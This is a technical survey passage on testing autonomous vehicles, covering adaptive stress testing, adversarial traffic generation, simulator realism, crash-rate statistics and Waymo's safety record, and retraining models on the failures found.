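Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each time step, their adversary chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise to add to the car's measurements of them. It receives these rewards:

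- 0 for a crash
- −log(1 + *M*) for each step before a crash, where *M* measures how far the action is from what the pedestrian model expects, in standard deviations
- −10,000, minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian, if the run ends without a crash

The second reward favours ordinary behaviour, and the adversary can use the distance penalty to judge whether it is getting closer. The driving program ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the adversary learned to exploit this.

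The rewards do not guarantee a plausible crash. Even if every action in a 100-step run were 1,000 standard deviations from normal, the penalty would be about 690 points, far less than the 10,000 for finding no crash. An absurd crash therefore scores better than no crash, so testers have to check how likely the adversary's best result is. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the pedestrian model, which here assumes that people hold their course on average, wherever the car is.

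By default, the method also doesn't distinguish failures the car could have avoided from those it couldn't. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran it with two cars and two pedestrians and collected 25 failures, in all of which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for failures unlike those already found, a new set of 25 included four in which the car caused the danger to a pedestrian and six in which the two cars came too close to each other.

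In a separate test with one pedestrian, they counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which set minimum safe distances and required responses. The search had previously found mostly pedestrians walking into the side of a passing car, but with this restriction it found cases in which the car failed to stop because of sensor noise. However, a car can follow every rule and still have a crash that an alert driver would have prevented.

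Lee also describes a differential version, which searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to compare new software with the previous version. If the previous version does not crash in exactly the same traffic, the new software's crash was avoidable.

### Traffic models that learn from recordings

A generative traffic model learns from recorded driving to predict what each road user might do next. Testers can then select dangerous behaviour from its likely predictions. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a model that chooses among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. At each decision, SaFeR considers the 20 most probable combinations for one vehicle and picks the one that brings that vehicle closest to the tested car. A second network estimates whether the tested car could still escape, and SaFeR avoids moves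 that would make a crash inevitable.

Cui and colleagues scored each method twice on 1,000 recorded situations from Waymo. For the collision rate, the car followed its recorded path without reacting. For the solution rate, a planner called DiffusionPlanner drove it and tried to avoid the crash:

| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
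| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the escape check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The method that caused the most collisions also left the planner the fewest ways to avoid a crash. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's crashes were theoretically unavoidable, but the result shows only that one planner could not avoid them. The comparison may also favour SaFeR, because SaFeR's escape network learned partly from situations in which DiffusionPlanner was driving.

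Giving SaFeR more moves to choose from raises its collision rate but makes the traffic less plausible. With the 10 most probable moves, the collision rate was 20%. With 50, it was 79%, but the vehicle's speeds matched recorded traffic much less well. Other generative methods handle this trade-off differently. *CCFM* (2026) makes the collision a constraint on the generated traffic and lets the tester choose the type of collision. *RCG* (2025) bases its choices on the structure of real crashes, and criticises two earlier methods for favouring near-collisions so strongly that the adversary behaves unrealistically.

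Random sampling is the best of these methods for measuring how often failures happen, but the worst for finding rare ones. Optimisation is simple to add when a scenario has a few clear parameters. Adaptive stress testing suits failures that develop over many steps, including sensor errors. A generative model is the natural choice when the other drivers must behave like people. Whatever the method, testers should rerun each crash with a competent reference driver before they ask engineers to fix it.

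### UniAD and VAD in adversarial traffic

Most of these searches tested planners that received exact positions. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (December 2025) presented a closed-loop platform for end-to-end models that need camera images. They tested UniAD and VAD on 500 road segments from Waymo's recordings.

The platform runs each segment twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the tested model drives, and the platform saves the model's path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles. The platform scores each path *τ* against the saved one:

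Score(*τ*) = *p* · *c*^(*w*₁) · e^(−*w*₂*J*), where *c* = *γ*^(*t*−1)

Here *p* is the path's predicted probability, *t* is the time step at which a vehicle on that path would first hit the car, and *J* measures how jerky the motion is. Because *γ* is between 0 and 1, earlier collisions score higher. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the relative importance of the terms. In the second run, the vehicle follows the path with the highest score. In both runs, an image generator draws what the car's cameras would see.

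| | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, adversarial | VAD, ordinary | VAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Average route completed | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| Collision score (1 is best) | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road (1 is best) | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

The driving score, which combines NAVSIM's score with route completion, fell by 48% for UniAD and 45% for VAD. Both models stayed on the road as well as before, so the loss came mainly from collisions. UniAD's clear lead in ordinary traffic almost disappeared.

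The results don't show how many of those collisions were the models' fault, because Geng and colleagues did not check whether a competent driver could have avoided them. The score also does little to limit implausible behaviour. A path that never hits the car has a *c* of zero, so if only one of the 32 paths leads to a collision, it gets the highest score however improbable it is.

The models also had two handicaps in the simulator. They received new images only twice a second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres, and they detected objects less well in generated images. On nuScenes, UniAD's detection mAP was 37.9 with real images and 18.5 with generated ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic and not to the images, which look realistic to a person. The images can't explain the whole drop in driving performance, since the same generator produced them in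 ordinary traffic. But a model that detects half as well may drive adequately in ordinary traffic and still detect a car cutting in too late. Running the same traffic in another simulator would help to show how often that happened.

### Four kinds of simulator

The same model did far better in one simulator than in another in Gao and colleagues' turning tests. Engineers therefore need to know how a simulator differs from real driving before they trust the failures found in it.

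| Simulator | What the model receives | What testers can change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Computer graphics and simulated lidar | Almost everything | Images unlike the training data |
| Reconstruction | A recorded street, redrawn from the car's new position | The car's path, within limits | Distortion away from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | Sensor data drawn by a neural network | Almost anything, by example or text | Convincing details that are wrong |
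| Perception error model | A list of objects with errors added | Traffic and errors | Errors unlike the real detector's |

A game engine such as CARLA gives testers exact, repeatable control, so it is well suited to testing a planner. Reconstructions look more like real streets. Many use Gaussian splats, small, soft-edged patches of colour that software arranges in three dimensions until they reproduce the recorded frames. *Cam2Sim* (2026) can run the same recorded drive with either CARLA's graphics or splats, so testers can compare how a model steers with each.

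Simulated traffic may behave unrealistically even when the street looks realistic. In the AlpaSim reconstructions that *Lao Siji* (2026) used, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, as they do in *DriveE2E*. If the tested model brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, and that collision would be an artefact of the simulator.

A perception error model skips the images. It takes the true positions of all objects and removes, moves or delays some of them, as the real detector would. This needs little enough computation for millions of simulation runs, but it only works for a driving model that takes a list of objects as input. The errors have to depend on distance, object type and what is blocking the view, and they have to last for realistic lengths of time. If a detector misses a cyclist in 20% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses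 five frames in a row about 0.03% of the time. Real misses tend to be consecutive, for instance while a van hides the cyclist, so a simulator with independent errors would make the planner look much safer than it is.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with engineers at several companies, who judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used for. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, which they found particularly hard to simulate because of effects such as lighting and shadows.

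### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, announced a generative simulator called the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

With Waymo's new simulation model, engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and its users, or describe the weather, time of day or a whole scene in text. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. A more efficient version handles longer scenes. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads, but its announcement doesn't include how many of the virtual miles use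 the new model.

Waymo published videos of simulated drives and interactive lidar scenes, which include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo also claims that splat reconstructions break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, while its own model remains realistic and consistent. The announcement gives no measurements to support this, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that it includes no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

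Looking realistic is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, as with Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog. Lidar data is even harder to judge by eye, and Waymo's model has to infer it when the source is a dashcam video. Waymo could test the model on ordinary scenes by simulating drives it had also recorded and publishing how often its detector found the same objects in both. It would have little real data for checking rare scenes such as the elephant, which are a main reason for using the model.

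### Comparing real and simulated runs

Testers validate a simulator by running the same scenarios in reality and in simulation. As in track tests of attacks, they should include scenarios the model passed in simulation as well as ones it failed.

For the cut-in, testers might use a soft dummy car on a test track and record each car's position, the sensor data and the tested car's commands. They then rebuild the track in the simulator, start the tested car at the same speed and move the dummy along its recorded path. They need to run both versions several times.

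Testers first compare perception by giving the model real and simulated images from the same positions and checking when it first detects the other car and where it locates that car. Small differences can reverse a result. If the tested model detects the cut-in 0.3 seconds earlier in simulation, the gap it needs falls from 20.3 to 17.3 metres. It then avoids the crash at 18 metres in simulation, and the test misses a real failure.

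The testers then compare measures such as when the car brakes, the path it takes, the smallest gap it leaves and whether it crashes. If the runs differ, they can look for the cause by replacing one part at a time. Giving the planner the true positions removes perception errors. Replaying the real car's steering and braking commands in the simulator tests the simulated vehicle alone.

Suppose testers repeat 20 simulated failures and 20 simulated passes on the track. If 14 of the failures recur, 30% of the simulated failures were false alarms. If 3 of the passes become failures, 15% of the simulated passes were wrong. Wrong passes can matter more than false alarms when passes far outnumber failures. If 500 of 10,000 simulated scenarios are failures, and the testers chose both sets of 20 at random, these rates imply that the simulator found 350 real failures and missed 1,425, or 80% of the total.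 The estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. Even if none of the 20 passes had failed on the track, the true rate of wrong passes could plausibly be as high as 14%.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them reported more than one of four kinds of measure: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

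### What a small car did on real and simulated tracks

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), did make these comparisons. They drove a small indoor car around obstacles and built a digital copy of the car and its tracks. They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end model trained on real camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor.

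The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In the first, the real car moved but the driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
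|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 0/3 |

Seven of the real runs (24%) and five of the simulated runs (17%) failed, but never with the same system on the same track, so the simulator did not correctly predict any failure. Comparing only the overall failure rates would hide this and could make the simulator seem only slightly too optimistic.

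To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the difference between its path and the simulated path fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, so perception was the main cause. The simulated vehicle also moved inaccurately. Given the same commands as the real car, it travelled 30% too far in a straight line, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using a real car with simulated sensors corrects these errors, but that setup still failed all five runs with the end-to-end model on the hard track.

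Mixed reality matched the number of failures in every case, although exactly where the car left its lane sometimes differed. That is good evidence for keeping real sensor data in a test, but the samples are small. The study also used a tiny car indoors with stationary obstacles, so it can't show how well mixed reality would reproduce a motorway cut-in.

Because tests with larger vehicles are more dangerous, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to decide where a real car could safely attempt a J-turn, a fast reversal of direction. Comparing the real turns with 98 simulated ones exposed a defect that neither set of data revealed alone. However, the real trials were all at low speed, in conditions where the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed. They could therefore reveal failures that the simulator had missed,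 but could not check whether the failures it predicted would happen in a real car.

When real tests are too dangerous or expensive, testers can at least repeat a failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This should remove many false alarms, but it can discard a real failure that only one simulator reproduces. If all three show the road more clearly than a real camera would, a crash that could happen on a real road may not occur in any of them.

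## Estimating failure rates and what remains unseen

Methods such as adaptive stress testing find crashes, but they don't show how often a car would crash on the road. Engineers also need to estimate the failure rate and have some idea of how often the car will meet conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a particular kind of failure, such as a fatal crash. The true rate is probably not zero, but it can't be very high either. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

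e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. At any higher rate, a fleet that drove *n* miles would have at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The same rule works for separate trials if there are enough of them. After 20 runs on a test track without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

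RAND, an American research institute, used this reasoning in 2016 to calculate how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The United States had 32,719 traffic deaths in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the fleet would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 500 taxis, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would take eight years to drive that far.

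The requirement has barely changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. The 2024 rate of 1.19 would have given 252 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but winter quarters tend to be low. In 2014, the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter but 1.08 for the whole year.

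A single death raises the requirement considerably, even if another driver caused it. The table shows how far a fleet must drive before the 95% upper limit falls to 1.10 per 100 million miles, if each fatal crash kills one person:

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 572 million |
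| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 705 million |
| 10 | 16.96/*n* | 1.54 billion |

These distances would only show that the fleet is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. Over 4.9 billion miles at the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. The fleet's count would typically vary by 6 or 7 either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. A fleet that was 20% safer would show a gap at least that large only about half the time.

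RAND's calculation for the improvement used a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this approximation as inaccurate when there are few crashes. It is reasonable for 43 deaths but poor for two or three, so the table uses exact limits.

### Rare conditions

If a slice makes up 0.1% of all driving, a fleet has to drive 272 billion miles in total to cover 272 million miles in that slice. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 1,300 years.

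Engineers can reduce the distance by counting less serious outcomes, because these are more common. Waymo publishes human crash rates for the streets its taxis use, and the table applies the 3/*n* rule to them:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Total miles for a 0.1% slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (US, all roads) | 0.011 | 272 million | 272 billion |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 14 billion |
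| Crash that deploys an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 1.9 billion |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.8 billion |

A large fleet can drive far enough to estimate its overall injury rate, but a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car might avoid most minor collisions in town and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast, dark road.

The table also assumes that people crash as often in the slice as elsewhere. If people die ten times as often per mile in dense fog, a driverless fleet needs only a tenth of the distance to show that it matches them. But few places record how far people drive in fog, so the human rate for the slice is usually unknown.

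Testing many slices also increases the chance that at least one limit is too low. With 20 slices and a 95% limit for each, about one limit will be too low on average if every slice's true failure rate is just above the limit that a clean record would give. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, engineers can allow each a 0.25% chance of error. The limit for a clean record then becomes 6/*n*, so each slice needs twice the distance to reach the same limit.

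### Testing rare dangers more often

In a simulator, engineers can create rare conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. With importance sampling, they test dangerous cases far more often than they occur on the road, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives each test a weight equal to its real-world probability *p* divided by its test probability *q*. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed tests' weights divided by the total number of tests.

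Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cut-ins in which the speeds vary, so some cars avoid a crash even when the gap is short:

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins (*p*) | Share of tests (*q*) | Weight (*p*/*q*) | Tests | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 98.9% | 20% | 4.945 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 to 20 m | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 400 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Under 12 m | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |

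The car crashed in 24% of the tests, but the weighted crashes add up to 1.5, so the estimated rate is 0.15% of real cut-ins. If the tester had drawn 1,000 cut-ins at random from real traffic, one or two would have ended in a crash, too few for a useful estimate. Matching the precision of these 1,000 tests would take about 62,000 random ones.

The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. Suppose the figure of 0.1% for the shortest gaps came from a city with patient drivers, but the car will drive in a city where such gaps make up 2% of cut-ins. The weight should then be 0.05, so the 200 crashes count as 10 instead of 0.5, and the estimated rate rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. More simulation can't correct this, because every additional crash with a short gap would get the same wrong weight.

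A correct weight can also make an estimate unreliable if it is very large. Suppose 1% of real cut-ins involve a trailer, but the program tests a trailer only once in 10,000 runs, which gives a weight of 100. About nine times out of ten, a batch of 1,000 tests includes no trailer, so the estimate leaves out trailers. If one does appear and the car hits it, that crash alone raises the estimate from 0.15% to about 10%. Testers can guard against this by giving every realistic case a reasonable chance of selection and publishing the largest weights with the result.

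Choosing *q* is harder when the car fails in several unrelated situations. If the tests concentrate on short gaps, they may almost never include a second danger, such as a stationary lorry behind a bend. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes earlier research that addresses this by finding the most likely case within each dangerous group and sampling around all of these cases.

### Making traffic dangerous only at critical moments

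In moving traffic, each road user makes a new decision many times a second, and the weight of a test is the product of *p*/*q* over all those decisions. A ten-second test with five vehicles that each decide ten times a second includes 500 decisions. The weight would be about 20,000 if every ratio were 1.02, and 0.00004 if every ratio were 0.98. A program that alters all the traffic slightly can therefore produce useless estimates.

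Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2023 using dense reinforcement learning. Most moments in traffic are harmless, and the program learns nothing from them about causing a crash, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. In the tests, the surrounding vehicles drive normally until a critical moment, when the program makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. If it raises the probability from 1% to 20% at two moments and changes nothing else, the weight is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The same tests can therefore be used to find crashes and estimate their rate.

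*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach by using dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic, because moments that are critical for one driving system may be harmless for another.

Traffic simulators can also estimate a crash rate without staging attacks, if the tested driving system crashes often enough. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system's planner received the exact positions of other road users, and the simulated vehicle crashed once every 240 miles. According to the paper, this is about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles.

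That comparison probably overstates the gap, because US crashes involve almost two vehicles on average. According to Waymo, the country had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A single car's crashes should be compared with the rate per vehicle, which would reduce the ratio to about 1,300. The larger uncertainty is whether Autoware would crash this often on a real road, and the result includes no real mileage to check that against.

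### How often the next observation will be new

All these estimates are for conditions that somebody has included. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the conditions seen so far to estimate how often new ones will appear. If *N* observations include *f*₁ types that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

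*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁/*N*

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual objects on the road and engineers sort them into types, such as "ladder" or "lorry carrying a stop sign". If 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next object is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

This works because the next object on the road is in much the same position as one picked at random from the 10,000 recordings and set aside. In 120 cases out of 10,000, the remaining recordings would contain nothing of the same type, so the object would have counted as new. The estimate's margin of error also depends on how many types appeared twice. If 60 did, the plausible range would be roughly 0.9 to 1.5%.

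If the fleet records 150 unusual objects a day, about two a day should be new types at first. The formula can't predict how many types are still unseen, because the 1.2% could consist of 100 fairly rare types or 100,000 extremely rare ones. It also doesn't show whether the new types are dangerous, since it counts a strange bus shelter the same as a lorry that makes the car brake on a motorway.

The estimate depends on how engineers define a type. If they replace "animal" with "dog", "deer" and "escaped horse", more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also covers only what the cars record, so objects they fail to detect may never be counted.

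### When old observations stop applying

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the observations are independent and that the next one comes from the same mixture of conditions. Ordinary fleet data can violate the first assumption. If 20 taxis record the same overturned lorry, overturned lorries will look common even though there was only one. Engineers can prevent this by counting events instead of recordings.

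The second assumption fails when the fleet moves. After an American fleet has recorded 10,000 objects, the estimated chance that the next one at home will be something new may be 1.2%, but in Japan the fleet will meet unfamiliar signs and vehicles on its first day. Engineers would have to start a new count there. The mileage bound has the same weakness, since 300 million miles in Phoenix do not set a limit on the failure rate in Tokyo.

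A software update can change which objects on the road cause a failure, so counts of failure types and mileage without a failure describe only the version that was driving. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles in a year without a death and receives an update every month. Each version has driven 25 million miles, so the upper limit on the latest version's death rate is 12 per 100 million miles, about 11 times the US average. Treating the year as a single record assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Waymo combines data from its software versions this way because dividing the data would make the results less certain. It relies on a separate process to approve each release.

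Deliberate attacks have no stable probability, since a sticker that is absent from 10,000 observations may appear at ten junctions the day after somebody publishes the pattern. Importance sampling therefore can't produce a rate for attacks unless the tester assumes how often people will attempt them. Testers can still use it to estimate how often a particular attack would succeed across different weather and traffic.

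### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo has published the mileage needed to compare a large driverless fleet with human drivers. The latest comparison known to have passed peer review is Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 85% for serious injuries, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 96% for crashes at intersections. Of the study's eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

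Waymo has since updated the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and added Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The total distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo says its mileage is still too small to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

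Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show that the software avoids human mistakes, but not whether it would cause fatal crashes of its own.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the regulator, while people often don't report crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read every report and counted only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had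 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60 to 75%).

The judgement was subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as crashes, which makes Waymo look worse. However, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, with nobody inside to injure, so injury rates make a driverless fleet look somewhat safer than its driving alone would. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbag crashes fell by a similar amount.

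### Which human drivers to compare with

The two sources disagree about individual cities, mainly because they use different human benchmarks. The table shows crashes with an injury per million miles:

| | Human drivers, Waymo's figure | Human drivers, IIHS | Waymo cars, Waymo's figure | Waymo cars, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
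| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0 |

Waymo's benchmark assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate by about 47%. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, that correction explains nearly all the difference between Waymo's benchmark and IIHS's. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as IIHS's after accounting for the correction. Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

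Weighting by location seems fairer, since it compares drivers on similar streets, but the result depends heavily on how well the weighting is done. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of these four cities by Waymo's figures (90%), but a smaller reduction than Phoenix by IIHS's figures (76% versus 81%). For crashes of all severities, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

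Time of day matters too, because people crash more often late at night, when Waymo's fleet does a relatively large share of its driving. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for both place and time over 127 million miles and found that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than a matched group of human drivers would have had.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the average human-driven car is old and has less safety equipment, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent ones, so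 newer equipment explains little of the difference. But the human drivers included people who were drunk or distracted, so none of these comparisons shows that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person.

### Other roads and other cities

Even a large fleet has little data on some kinds of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. The confidence interval ran from 62% below to 269% above, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo, using a longer record, counts 9 injury crashes with cyclists where it would expect 65 for human drivers, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement.

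The Austin results are even less certain. IIHS found a crash rate 3% above the human rate, but based this on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high.

More miles in the same cities would narrow these ranges without showing how the cars would perform elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Most competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. But a company with the same mix as Waymo could crash ten times as often per mile.

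Waymo's comparison includes only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. Its five areas also have no appreciable snowfall. The relevant *n* for a snowy street in Boston is therefore close to zero, no matter how many miles the fleet drives in Phoenix, so 3/*n* sets no useful limit on the failure rate there.

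## Retraining the model on the failures found

When tests reveal a failure, engineers usually try to fix it by retraining the model. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses in situations it already handles, so it can cause new failures. Engineers therefore have to choose training data that match the failure, then test the retrained model as thoroughly as the original.

### Which part to retrain

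Giving a detector more pictures of cyclists won't help if the planner drives into cyclists the detector has already found. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark in which the car will hit another vehicle unless it reacts. The end-to-end models DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive had each detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their crashes, so the researchers retrained only the planning layers.

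The criterion for detection was lenient. A vehicle counted as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, even if the model misjudged its speed. Some of these planning failures may therefore have begun as perception errors.

### Real recordings, altered recordings and synthetic scenes

Real recordings of the condition that caused the failure match it most closely. They are practical to collect for Japanese stop signs but not for near-crashes. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, so 10,000 hours of recordings would contain less than 3 hours of them.

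Augmentation alters existing recordings in ways that change the correct answer predictably or not at all. Engineers can blur a picture of a stop sign and keep the label, or mirror a street along with the path through it. This takes little work, but the model learns to handle only the changes that the software can imitate. Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog, for example, did not help detectors in real fog. Engineers can also redraw a scene as if the car had drifted off its path and add the route back, which recordings rarely contain.

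Synthetic scenes can add a danger that never occurred. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt streets from nuScenes with Gaussian splats and put one recorded vehicle on a collision course with the car. A program then computed a path for the car to swerve or brake in time, which became the training label. The 53 streets yielded 188 usable scenes, each taking about 20 minutes to compute. The researchers retrained SparseDrive and UniAD on 100 of these scenes and 100 real ones.

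After retraining, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The researchers had also added nine evasive paths to the 18 standard paths on which the model bases its plans. Adding them without retraining raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the retraining.

After retraining, UniAD's three-second path error on 20 synthetic test scenes fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The model may mainly have learned to interpret the synthetic data. Before retraining, its planned position was already 7 metres off after one second, the distance a car travels in that time at 26 km/h.

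### Scenes aimed at one model

Seyam and colleagues designed scenes around the weaknesses of a particular model. They copied the model's planning layers and gave the copy object positions instead of images, which let them calculate how another vehicle's steering and acceleration would affect the planned path. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per model, compared with an estimated 4,300 using the complete model, which would have required new video for every attempt. They discarded the 15% of attacks in which no path kept the car 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction delay. Generating video for the final 50 scenes took another 70 GPU-hours.

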